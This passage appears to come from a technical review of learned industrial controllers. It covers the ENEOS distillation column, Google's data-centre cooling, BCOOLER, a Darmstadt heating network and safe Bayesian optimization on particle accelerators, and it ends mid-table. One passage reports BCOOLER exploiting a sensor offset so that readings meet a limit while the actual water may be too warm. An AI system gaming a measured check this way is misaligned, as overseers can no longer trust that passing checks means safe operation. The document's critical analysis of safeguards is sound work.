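The project began in August 2020. Engineers built the simulator from the plant's design information and operating data, and trained the policy on it. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then used past data to check whether the policy's control was stable and what it did when problems occurred. Using live data, they also checked product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. The engineers retrained the policy if they could not explain its behaviour or if the energy benefit was unclear.

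Past data can show what the policy would have commanded, but not how the column would have responded. The next stage tested those responses. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the control system. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, that would be about 17,500 decisions. This stage is the most convincing part of the commissioning, but it did not test the recommendations that operators rejected, which nobody filters out in closed loop.

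The team then connected the policy to the valves. Fixed rules limited its commands, and the existing alarms, interlocks and shutdown systems stayed active, so the AI model was, in Sakura's words, "never the only safety barrier". The plant's technical staff checked the connections to these systems beforehand and planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. Operators could stop the policy and return to ordinary control.

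The operators had the power to stop the policy, but a member of the plant team recalls in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several phoned during the first closed-loop run to ask whether they could. They were nervous because the policy was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Chemical Processing adds that the run would count as a success only if the AI controlled the column for at least 30 days. Stopping it early might therefore have spoiled the demonstration, which gave operators a bad incentive to let it run. A plant can remove this incentive by stating in advance that anyone may stop the policy without asking and that a stop will not count against the trial.

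### The trial and the years since

The first closed-loop run lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and ended with planned maintenance. Sakura reported that operators never took over manually and that no product fell outside specification. The policy then ran for a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C and the feed changed daily. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, and Sakura had attributed no problems to the model.

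All these figures come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. Yokogawa measures this cut against the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, applies the same percentage to the whole column's steam consumption, which would be a larger saving if the column also uses steam for other purposes. The companies also did not alternate the policy with manual control under similar conditions, so differences in weather, feed or throughput could account for part of the 40%.

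The evidence that the column has run steadily is better, because off-specification product would have been easy to notice. The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant team hopes to keep it within 2%.

### One policy or several

Accounts differ on whether the same policy has run throughout. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the 2022 shutdown. Donepudi and colleagues say the model resumed without retraining. But the later case story says a new version "with even higher stability" began operating in April 2022, after Yokogawa had modified the model using information about its behaviour and ENEOS's data analyses. The accounts are compatible if the old version would still have worked but the companies chose to replace it anyway.

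The column's controller is probably retrained and frozen between versions, rather than learning online. Donepudi and colleagues liken FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning", but their diagram shows Yokogawa generating the model at its office and then installing it on a station at the customer's site. The commercial service that Yokogawa launched in February 2023 likewise separates the learning service from the licence to run a finished model (Yokogawa, 2023).

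At the time of the interview, the plant team was building another version and planned to return to the current one if the new one did not work. Keeping the old version is sensible, but it helps only if someone notices a problem with the new one in time. The companies do not describe a formal approval procedure for new versions. If the April 2022 version drew on the closed-loop run, it can hardly have repeated the six months of hand-entered advice, because that run had ended at most ten weeks earlier.

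### What a clean record can prove

If a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

| Operation without a failure | 95% upper bound, failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 280 hours, or 12 days |
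| 1 year | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 months |
| 4 years, about 35,000 hours | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 months |
| 34 years, about 300,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |

The 35-day run is therefore compatible with an average of one dangerous failure every 12 days. The four-year record is much better, but its upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures is still almost nine times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band for continuous operation.

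ENEOS does not need SIL 1 from this controller, because other systems provide the protection. The controller's record still matters, because the calculation behind those systems typically assumes that a control loop fails once in ten years. Confirming that rate from the record alone would take 30 years without a failure. The figures in the table are also optimistic, since they count shutdowns as running time and treat "no model-related problems" as "no dangerous failures". A log of every time an operator stopped the policy or a fixed limit overrode its command would be more informative, because such events should be far more common than accidents.

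Retraining weakens the bound on the failure rate, because each new version has to build its own record. The 840 hours belong to the version that ran before April 2022. If the plant installed a new version every year, after four years the current one would have at most a year's record, and its bound would be one failure in four months. The new version may well be better than the old, but nobody can establish that from the old version's hours, because retraining can change the commands in any state, including states that the old version handled well.

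Some of the record can carry over if engineers can show what changed. They could replay a year of recorded states through both versions. If the commands are almost identical in 98% of the states, the old version's operating hours are still good evidence about those states, and testing can concentrate on the other 2%. But small differences can gradually steer the column into states that the old policy never reached, so engineers also have to check for this in a simulator or during another period in which operators enter the controller's advice by hand.

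An engineer could instead discount the old hours. If each old hour counts as half, 35,000 old hours and 2,000 new ones total 19,500, which gives a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. But the half weight is a judgement about how similar the versions are, and it needs its own justification.

A third possibility is to gather evidence about the process that produces the versions. If four successive versions are safe, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 53% of versions from that process are bad. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 successive safe versions. No plant will retrain its column's controller that many times, but it is easy to do in a simulator.

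### Certifying a policy in simulation

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, use hundreds of simulated policies to decide whether a new one should go into service. They run each policy under stresses such as sensor noise, delay and drift, and score each scenario as

1 − (0.5 · violation rate + 0.3 · tail risk + 0.2 · recovery time as a share of the run)

A policy fails a scenario if it scores below 0.8. It is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of scenarios drawn from the "deployment contract", a statistical description of the conditions expected in service. In the tests, 70% of the contract was normal operation and 30% was stress.

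The procedure has four steps:

1. A Gaussian process models the policy's score across the stress conditions. It directs further simulations to conditions where the score is close to 0.8, the model is uncertain, and the contract makes the conditions likely.
2. A neural network, trained on 200 other policies, turns the results into a predicted risk between 0 and 1.
3. A separate set of 500 policies shows how far the network underestimates risk. Each gets an error of zero if it is safe, and 1 minus its predicted risk if it is unsafe. The safety margin q is the 451st smallest error, so about 90% of the errors are no larger.
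4. The rule approves the policy if predicted risk plus q is at most 0.05, and rejects it if predicted risk alone exceeds 0.05. In between, it abstains and leaves the plant to a conventional controller.

With q = 0.02, for example, the rule approves a predicted risk of 0.03, abstains at 0.04 and rejects at 0.06. If q exceeds 0.05, it approves nothing.

This technique, conformal calibration, guarantees that the probability of a policy being both approved and unsafe is at most 10%. That limit applies to all the policies submitted, not just those approved, so if the rule approved only a fifth of them, half of the approved ones could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

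Jang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated processes. One was a proprietary model of a paper machine with 18 sensors and 3 actuators, where the paper's weight had to stay within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark with 52 measurements, 12 adjustable inputs and 21 types of disturbance. Averaged over both, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, against 8.6% for the best competing method. The rule reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4%. The search needed about 152 simulations per policy, while the closest competing method needed 185 and the others 280 or more.

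The fallback may not be safe either. When the rule abstains, a form of robust MPC takes over. Robust MPC had an unsafe share of 11.2% in the same comparison, although the fallback version works to tighter limits.

The results depend heavily on how closely conditions match the contract. The unsafe share rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. An inaccurate simulator of the plant undermines the guarantee in a similar way. Jang and colleagues recommend running a policy in shadow mode, where it issues commands that nobody carries out, before relying on the certificate.

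The guarantee also holds only if the new policy resembles a random draw from the same source as the 500 calibration policies. Ordinary engineering practice breaks this condition. The ENEOS team had its policy retrained until the engineers were satisfied, so it was no longer a random draw. The policy may be safer than average, or it may only be better at passing the engineers' tests.

Even a valid certificate is a weak guarantee by the standards of plant safety. A paper-machine run lasts eight hours, so a policy that fails in one run out of 20 fails about once every 160 hours. The 840-hour trial at Yokkaichi already supported a stronger claim, although it used a different definition of failure. The method is more useful for screening out bad versions before the slow stage in which operators enter the controller's advice by hand. Screening each retrained version would take about 152 more simulations.

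## Cooling and factory energy systems: learned control compared with the old rules

ENEOS did not alternate its learned controller with manual operation, but that kind of comparison is easier in cooling and heating systems. These systems usually run on fixed rules, which stay installed as a fallback, and an hour of slightly warm water rarely harms a building. Operators can therefore switch between the rules and the learned controller and measure the difference.

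### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat. Water carries the heat to outdoor cooling towers, and large refrigeration machines called chillers help when the weather is too warm for the towers alone. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began using neural networks to advise the people who ran this equipment. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes networks that learned from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by that of its computers. Two other groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could drop any advice likely to break an operating limit.

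Some of the software's advice looked wrong. Jim Gao, who had helped design the cooling systems, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning* that he and the operators at an Iowa site thought the software had learned the wrong thing. They tried its settings anyway, and energy use dropped. Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI* gives Gao's example of the software recommending less water flow where conventional logic called for more.

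Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. Cutting the overhead by 15% would lower a PUE of 1.12 to about 1.10. Their published evidence was a graph of one typical test day, on which efficiency improved when the team switched the recommendations on and worsened when it switched them off. The graph is good evidence of an effect but a poor guide to its average size over a year. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticized the 40% claim in 2018 for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

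The operators then asked for automation because they were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes and typing in settings. The Yokkaichi operators later had to do much the same during their plant's advice stage. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the software now controlled the cooling directly at several sites, choosing new settings every five minutes.

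Google at first confined the software to a narrow operating range. Savings began at 12% and reached about 30% nine months later, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data. These savings were measured against each site's past performance, not against the old rules run in alternation with the software. The graph also shows a trailing twelve-month figure, which cannot average out seasonal differences until the software has run for a year. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the weather.

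### What the eight safeguards catch

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, each of which addresses a different fault.

| Safeguard | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Settings whose effects the networks cannot predict with confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Settings outside the operators' limits, which the cloud software checks first and the local control system checks again |
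| Constant communication between cloud and plant | A lost connection that would leave the plant following an old command |
| Continuous monitoring | A limit violation that follows from a command both checks had passed |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | A violation that no operator has dealt with |
| Smooth transfer | Sudden equipment changes caused by the failover itself |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | The loss of a working controller when the AI is off |
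| Human override | Anything an operator notices that no limit covers |

The second check runs at the site, so it still works if the cloud software miscalculates or a command arrives corrupted. Engineers now put similar checks between language-model agents and plant setpoints. But if both checks rely on the same thermometer and it sticks at a low value, both will allow a command that overheats the servers, and the monitoring will show nothing wrong.

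Google has published little about the system since. In *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a Google podcast apparently recorded in early 2025, a senior engineer says the company has used the software for several years and recalls savings of 15% to 40%. The software now also uses weather forecasts to adjust the cooling two hours ahead. Counts of how often the failover or the operators took over would be more useful for judging the safeguards.

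There is some doubt about whether Google's cooling controller uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case because the public sources may describe predictive control instead, but DeepMind's own researchers call it reinforcement learning. For oversight, the label matters less than the training data, which grew more than sixfold in the first nine months, so the controller that saved 30% was presumably not the one Google had launched.

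Evidence from other operators is also thin. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a study by Zhan and colleagues, who reported savings of 14–21% at one production data centre. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms.

### A controller that retrains every day

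The most detailed account of this approach comes from two commercial sites. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. Their controller, BCOOLER, uses an algorithm similar to Google's. It chooses which machines run and sets their setpoints, and ordinary control loops do the rest. Every five minutes it goes through four steps:

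1. It reads 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. All of them obey 59 fixed rules about the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predict what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They predict the average power use and the highest or lowest value of 24 measurements that have limits.
3. It discards every combination that might break a limit.
4. It picks one of the rest, usually the one with the lowest predicted power use.

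For a measurement with an upper limit u, a combination survives the third step only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). A predicted peak of 44.2 °F passes if σ is 0.5 and fails if σ is 1.

BCOOLER also penalizes a combination when the networks disagree about its power use, except in the 5% of decisions it uses to explore. Suppose the networks predict 400 kW, give or take 10, for one combination and 405 kW, give or take 30, for another. Normally BCOOLER adds the margin, compares 410 with 435 and picks the first. When exploring, about 14 times a day, it subtracts the margin, compares 390 with 375 and favours the second, because the networks would learn more from trying it. Exploratory choices have also passed the third step, so BCOOLER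 doesn't experiment with settings predicted to break a limit.

That protection depends on how accurate the predictions are. BCOOLER can guarantee that its own settings follow the rules, but Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that measurements stay within their limits. The water temperature, for example, also depends on the weather and the building's occupants.

The networks retrain every day on all the data collected so far, which is online learning unless someone approves each day's version.

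Early versions had a serious fault that the usual accuracy checks missed. The networks often ignored the settings and predicted power use from the weather, the load and other measurements. These predictions were accurate because the old rules had nearly always chosen the same settings in the same conditions. The data therefore contained little information about the effect of changing the settings, and the same lack of information caused bursting in self-tuning regulators. Such a network can predict tomorrow's energy use under the old rules very well but cannot predict what would happen if one chiller were off.

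The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers and past data led them to expect. For example, one chiller should use less power than two at a cooling load of about 700 kW, but more at 2,800 kW. They assembled a few dozen such relationships and used a new model's average error on them as the main criterion for deploying it. To fix the fault, they used only the relevant inputs for each group of predictions. They also trained only on BCOOLER's own data, even though the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

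### Alternating days at two sites

One site was a university chiller plant, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, BCOOLER and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's choices would not affect the other's results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and weighted the differences by how often those conditions occurred.

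BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. The trial is much better evidence than a comparison with past years, and Trane had tuned the old rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. But few buildings will get as much specialist attention as these two did. BCOOLER kept within most limits about as often as the old rules did. Both sometimes broke them, partly because the team had set some limits too tight.

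The savings grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather. They had no time to test these separately. BCOOLER saved the most in cool weather and at low loads, when the equipment had capacity to spare and there were more ways to run it.

The result comes from a learning process supported by a team of engineers. Each site ran under learned control for only about 45 days, spread over dozens of versions, which is far too little time to rule out rare failures.

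The old rules were also the fallback. BCOOLER could act only after an operator had flipped a switch, and control returned to the rules if it broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable settings. The latter happened because some of the limits contradicted each other. Google and DeepMind's engineers or Trane could also stop BCOOLER whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch to restart it. Because BCOOLER and the rules ran the plant on alternating days, any fault in the rules would have shown up quickly.

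### A heating network that did better in simulation

A comparison at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, Germany, is less favourable to learned control. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on the factory's heating network. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a boiler makes only heat. The controller can charge or discharge one storage tank, while a second tank acts as a passive buffer. The water at the top of the buffer should be at 70 °C during production and 55 °C when the network only heats the building.

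The baseline was the factory's rule-based controller. The learned policy took over its high-level decisions, choosing one of three options for both the boiler and the storage tank every three minutes. The local loops for pumps, valves and temperatures stayed as they were. The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation, so it did not learn during the test on the real system.

After calibration against the real network, the simulator's totals over two days were within 6% of the measured electricity and 5% of the measured gas. However, several of the calibrated values were at the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the model had an error that calibration could not fix.

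| | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation: learned | Real network, 3 days: rules | Real network: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency, % | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run time, hours (longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

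In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18%. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rules, and the shortfall in temperature was three times as large. The only improvement was slightly lower CO₂ emissions. Engineers call this the simulation-to-reality gap. A policy learns whatever works in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong, and an average error of 5% or 6% doesn't show how wrong the simulator is in the states the policy tends to reach.

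The fallback would not have detected this. During production, it restores the old rules only if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C, and an average shortfall of 3.5 °C at the top is far too small to trigger it. The policy also resumes automatically once the temperature is back in range, so a faulty policy could keep repeating the same mistake without anyone investigating. In the British regulator's terms, this fallback resembles an interlock rather than a trip.

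### Why the starting state matters

In simulation, both controllers started from identical conditions. On the real network, the researchers could reproduce the heat demand, electricity demand and operating mode, but not the starting temperatures of the storage tanks.

If a 5,000-litre tank starts one run 10 °C warmer than the other, it holds an extra 58 kWh of heat that the controller does not have to produce. For a factory that needs 1,500 kWh over the three days, that is almost 4% of the total, about the same as the cost difference between the two controllers. Lademann and colleagues reduce this problem by using measures such as cost per kWh instead of totals, but a warm tank also lets a controller wait for a better electricity price, and dividing by energy doesn't remove that advantage.

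The larger shortfall in temperature is harder to explain this way. If the figures are simple averages over 72 hours, a cold start could account for the difference only if it left the water an extra 15 °C too cold for more than 11 hours. Still, three days with each controller is a very short test. Repeating the runs in random order would help, as would heating the tanks to a set temperature before each run. The published *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* contains simulated and real results for this policy and two other types of controller, so others can check the comparison.

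### Bad sensors and drift

None of these projects reported an accident, but several things went wrong or could have. Luo and colleagues found sensors that stuck, jumped, or gave readings that were physically impossible or in different units from the limits. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation, but the team noticed others only by watching BCOOLER closely or after the old rules had taken over.

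They also observed drift. Chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once after cleaning. Temperature sensor readings drift, then jump after recalibration.

BCOOLER learned to compensate for a sensor error. The main water pipe had a limit of 45 °F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the pipe's sensor. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the reading on the pipe's sensor to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy.

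It could also go wrong in two ways, neither of which they report. If a technician corrects the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F will produce 47 °F water, but the networks will expect a different temperature until they relearn the relationship. Relearning may take a while, because after a month of operation the first day of new readings makes up only about 3% of the training data. And if the sensor on the main pipe is the faulty one, the water has been too warm all along, even though every check shows that it is within the limit. A person should therefore investigate when two sensors disagree, even if the controller copes well.

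### Costs missing from the reward

BCOOLER's reward includes only energy. Frequent starts wear out a chiller, but that cost appears months later and on a different budget. Suppose each start saves €1 of electricity and causes €5 of wear. A controller with an energy-only reward will start the chiller at every such opportunity. The site had a rule against switching a chiller on and off more than once in two hours, but a rule like this only limits the loss, because it still permits 12 starts a day, which would save €12 of electricity and cause €60 of wear.

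Luo and colleagues did not observe such damage. They used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers instead of leaving that to the networks, which predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The Darmstadt policy was trained with a penalty for starting equipment, but training still increased wear in exchange for other gains. In simulation, its mean run time fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, not far above the manufacturer's three-hour minimum for the heat and power units. For the same total running time, the units would start three and a half times as often. Whether this is a mistake depends on the true cost of a start, and the researchers had to estimate how heavily to weight the penalty against money. On the real network, the run times were almost equal, so extra wear on the units is only a possibility there.

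A reward can also include the right costs but discount future ones too heavily. The policy was supposed to store heat so that the units could run when electricity was expensive, but it made no use of price changes. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the lack of forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor γ. When a controller makes a decision every three minutes, or 480 a day, a small difference in γ determines whether tomorrow's prices affect its decisions. A euro saved tomorrow counts for less than one cent today if γ is 0.99 (0.99⁴⁸⁰), but for 62 cents if γ is 0.999.

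appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) advertises a controller that lets operators adjust its reward while it is running. This is convenient, but changing the reward changes how the controller behaves, even when nobody retrains the networks, so these adjustments should get the same review as a software update.

### Behaviour that operators do not recognize

Operators at Google have repeatedly seen the software do things they did not understand. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) relays a report that the software changed the cooling settings during a tornado watch in a way that seemed counterintuitive but saved energy. The engineer on Google's podcast describes watching it turn down the chillers and wondering "what is it doing?" before seeing that faster fans and pumps gave the same cooling for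 less power.

In Darmstadt, the policy repeatedly switched the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used the second heat and power unit. This kept the network stable, but in this case the odd behaviour came with worse results. The frequent switching may also wear out valves, although nobody measured the wear.

Strange behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether a controller is working. Operators who have seen a dozen strange decisions succeed may also accept one caused by a failed sensor, although none of these projects reported such a case. Operators could judge unusual commands more easily if the software displayed a prediction with each one, such as 80 kW less for the chillers and 20 kW more for the pumps within 15 minutes. If the meter readings then don't match the prediction, the operator has a reason to go back to the old rules without having to understand the decision.

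## Safe trial and error on particle accelerators

BCOOLER experimented in about one decision in 20, while an optimizer that tunes a particle accelerator experiments in nearly every decision, on the live machine. The High-Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland produces a proton beam of about 1.3 megawatts. If its magnets focus or steer the beam badly, stray protons hit the equipment and can damage it. Monitors measure these losses, and an interlock stops the beam when any reading exceeds its limit. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* that operators still have to experiment because simulations are usually too inaccurate to find good settings in advance and the machine's errors change over time.

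### Predicting the loss at an untried setting

The Gaussian process behind Bayesian optimization assumes that similar settings produce similar readings, and a function called the kernel defines "similar". A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

which is 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ determines how fast it falls. Let y hold the readings so far, measured from the model's starting guess. Let K hold the kernel values between the tried settings, and **k** those between the tried settings and a new setting x. With noise variance s², the prediction and its standard deviation are

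μ(x) = **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y  and  σ(x) = √(1 − **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**k**)

Suppose a loss signal must stay below 1. Kirschner and colleagues scale their model so that it treats untested settings as unsafe. Starting with a guess of 1, give or take 1, at every setting does the same here. The machine then gives one exact reading of 0.5 at setting 2. With ℓ = 2, the model predicts 0.51, give or take 0.20, at setting 2.4 and 0.70, give or take 0.80, at setting 4.

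A confidence bound adds a multiple β of the standard deviation σ to the prediction μ. If the optimizer may try only settings where μ + βσ is at most 1, it can go up to 2.49 with β = 2 and up to 2.94 with β = 1. Doubling the length scale ℓ doubles both distances from setting 2. The user's choices of β and ℓ therefore determine how far the first experiments may go.

### How SafeOpt certifies a setting

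SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, adds a limit on slope. The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe and a number L, the most that the signal can change per unit of setting. For a loss that should be as low as possible and must stay below 1, each round goes as follows:

1. The Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper bound on the loss at each setting. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds found so far.
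2. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some certified setting x satisfies (upper bound at x) + L · |x − x′| ≤ 1.
3. SafeOpt marks the certified settings where a low reading could certify new ones. These are the expanders.
4. It also marks the certified settings that could still turn out to be the best.
5. Among all the marked settings, it tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

The same rule thus covers both expanding the safe region and searching inside it, and the optimizer goes wherever it knows least.

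In the earlier example, the signal read 0.5 at setting 2. If L is 0.2, the setting must rise by at least 2.5 units before the signal can reach 1, so SafeOpt certifies settings up to 4.5. If noise means the true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, SafeOpt certifies settings only up to 4. A later reading of 0.7 at setting 4, with the same noise, would extend the certified range to 5.

Now suppose the true slope is 0.4. The signal at 4.5 may then reach 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.5, which is 50% above the limit, at a setting that SafeOpt had certified. A shorter first step, to setting 3, would have exposed the mistake. The signal there would read 0.9, which is still safe but has risen twice as fast as L permits, so an operator could stop. SafeOpt does not make this check. It also tends to go straight to the boundary of the safe region because the most uncertain settings usually lie there, as *Safe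 Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) points out.

### What the guarantee assumes

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in a run stays within the limit, and that after enough trials SafeOpt finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely. SafeOpt will not cross a ridge of high losses, even if a better setting lies beyond it. The proof needs all of the following.

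| Assumption | How it can fail on an accelerator |
|---|---|
| The starting setting is safe | The machine has drifted since someone last checked |
| The signal never changes faster than L | Losses jump when the edge of the beam starts to scrape a component |
| A known number B limits how complicated the signal is, as measured by the kernel | Nobody knows B |
| Noise averages zero and never exceeds a known size | A faulty monitor reads low |
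| The bounds use a prescribed multiplier | The software uses a convenient constant instead |
| Each reading depends only on the present setting | The beam has not settled after the last change |

The prescribed multiplier is √(2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)), where t is the number of the trial and γ measures how much t trials can reveal about the signal. At the tenth trial, with δ = 1% and γ = 1, the multiplier is more than 300. Almost nothing could be certified using bounds that extend 300 standard deviations either way, so people who wrote usable software chose a smaller multiplier.

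Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on simulated functions, film ratings and recorded data from spinal stimulation in rats. Their version uses one signal as both the goal and the safety measure. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to handle safety constraints separate from the goal, which an accelerator with hundreds of monitors needs.

### SwissFEL: 40 settings, one line at a time

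SafeOpt works through a list of candidate combinations of settings. Ten values for each of 40 settings would make 10⁴⁰ combinations, too many to list. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) introduced LineBO, which avoids this problem by searching along one line at a time. LineBO makes a few small moves around the best combination so far, estimates which direction improves the result, and searches along that line. It then repeats the process from the best point on the line. A safe version, SafeLineBO, uses SafeOpt to search each line.

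They tried the optimizer on SwissFEL, a machine at the same institute that sends electrons through rows of magnets called undulators to make X-ray pulses. The conference paper *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL* lists the 40 settings it adjusted: 24 target positions for the beam, 5 focusing magnets and 11 undulator gaps. The optimizer made one or two trials a second and reached good values after about 800 trials, or 15 minutes.

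For the main comparison, the team detuned the machine and ran each method twice from the same starting point. LineBO reached a higher pulse energy, and did so sooner, than Nelder–Mead, a standard method that moves a small cluster of trial points towards better results. In a separate test, the safe version took about 15 minutes to beat the setting that experts had previously found with another optimizer's help. It also did better than unconstrained LineBO, which wasted trials on very poor settings.

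The limit in these tests was a minimum pulse energy, which matters to scientists using the X-rays. The loss monitors were unavailable for technical reasons, so the tests showed that the method could keep a live machine within a limit, but not that it could prevent damaging losses.

### HIPA: 224 limits

In the 2022 experiments at HIPA, the optimizer adjusted magnets near the start of the machine to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. It also had to keep 224 signals, mostly from loss monitors and from current and temperature sensors, below their limits. Where a signal had a warning level below the level that stops the beam, the team used the warning level as the limit.

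The first tests ran the beam at about a twentieth of its production current, with five magnets detuned by hand. Nelder–Mead stopped the beam at step 12, and LineBO without constraints stopped it at step 19. CMA-ES, which samples a group of settings and moves the next group towards the best of them, crossed a warning level but did not stop the beam. The safe methods all finished without triggering an interlock. The safe methods and CMA-ES cut the losses to about the same level, and A-LineBO-loc, a safe version with a step limit, reached that level fastest.

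The second experiment used 16 magnets at full production current, starting from settings that were already good. CMA-ES stopped the beam after 50 steps, and a safe version that adjusted one magnet at a time stopped it after 110. A-LineBO-loc completed two runs without stopping the beam. Kirschner and colleagues report that it matched or beat both CMA-ES and the loss level that human operators achieve.

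Two runs without an interlock are encouraging but prove little, because they are compatible with an interlock in up to 78% of runs. The failure of the other safe version is at least as informative. At that stage the team had merged all 224 limits into a single limit on the worst reading at any moment, with no safety margin. Kirschner and colleagues think the merged signal may have been too jagged for the model, or a noisy monitor may already have been close to its limit. In the low-current experiment they used a margin of 10%.

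The step limit was probably a large part of the reason the good runs went well. A-LineBO-loc could move no more than 10% of the permitted range from its current best point. The limit also saved time, because the machine's own feedback loops take longer to settle after a big change. Without it, the optimization took about one and a half times as long.

The statistical bound was looser than the word "safe" suggests. Kirschner and colleagues set β to 1. Even if the model is right, a setting at the edge of the certified region then has a 16% chance of breaking the limit that defines that edge, unless there is an extra margin. They warn that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in ways the model does not account for. When a trial stops the beam, the protection system acts before the reading is recorded, so the optimizer has no data on how far the trial exceeded the limit.

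Because LineBO searches along a line, the software can plot the readings, the predicted losses and the stretch it classifies as safe. Operators can judge that stretch much more easily than they could judge a safe region in 16 dimensions. An engineer who thinks the stretch is too long can shorten the length scale before the next trial.

### When the proof does not cover the software

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of had replaced the prescribed multiplier with a rule of thumb. The quadrotor software used β = 2, and others used 3 or 4. The proof does not hold for any of these constants.

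To find out whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 artificial signals and ran each algorithm 10,000 times on each signal, with 20 trials per run. They also tested a newer formula for the multiplier, which is much tighter than the original and keeps the guarantee. It adds a term for noise to the signal's norm, the measure of complexity that B is supposed to limit. All the signals had a norm of 10, so the correct multiplier was always more than five times the customary 2.

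| Method | Runs that broke the limit, average | Same, for the worst signal | Runs that never got going | Final result, % of best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
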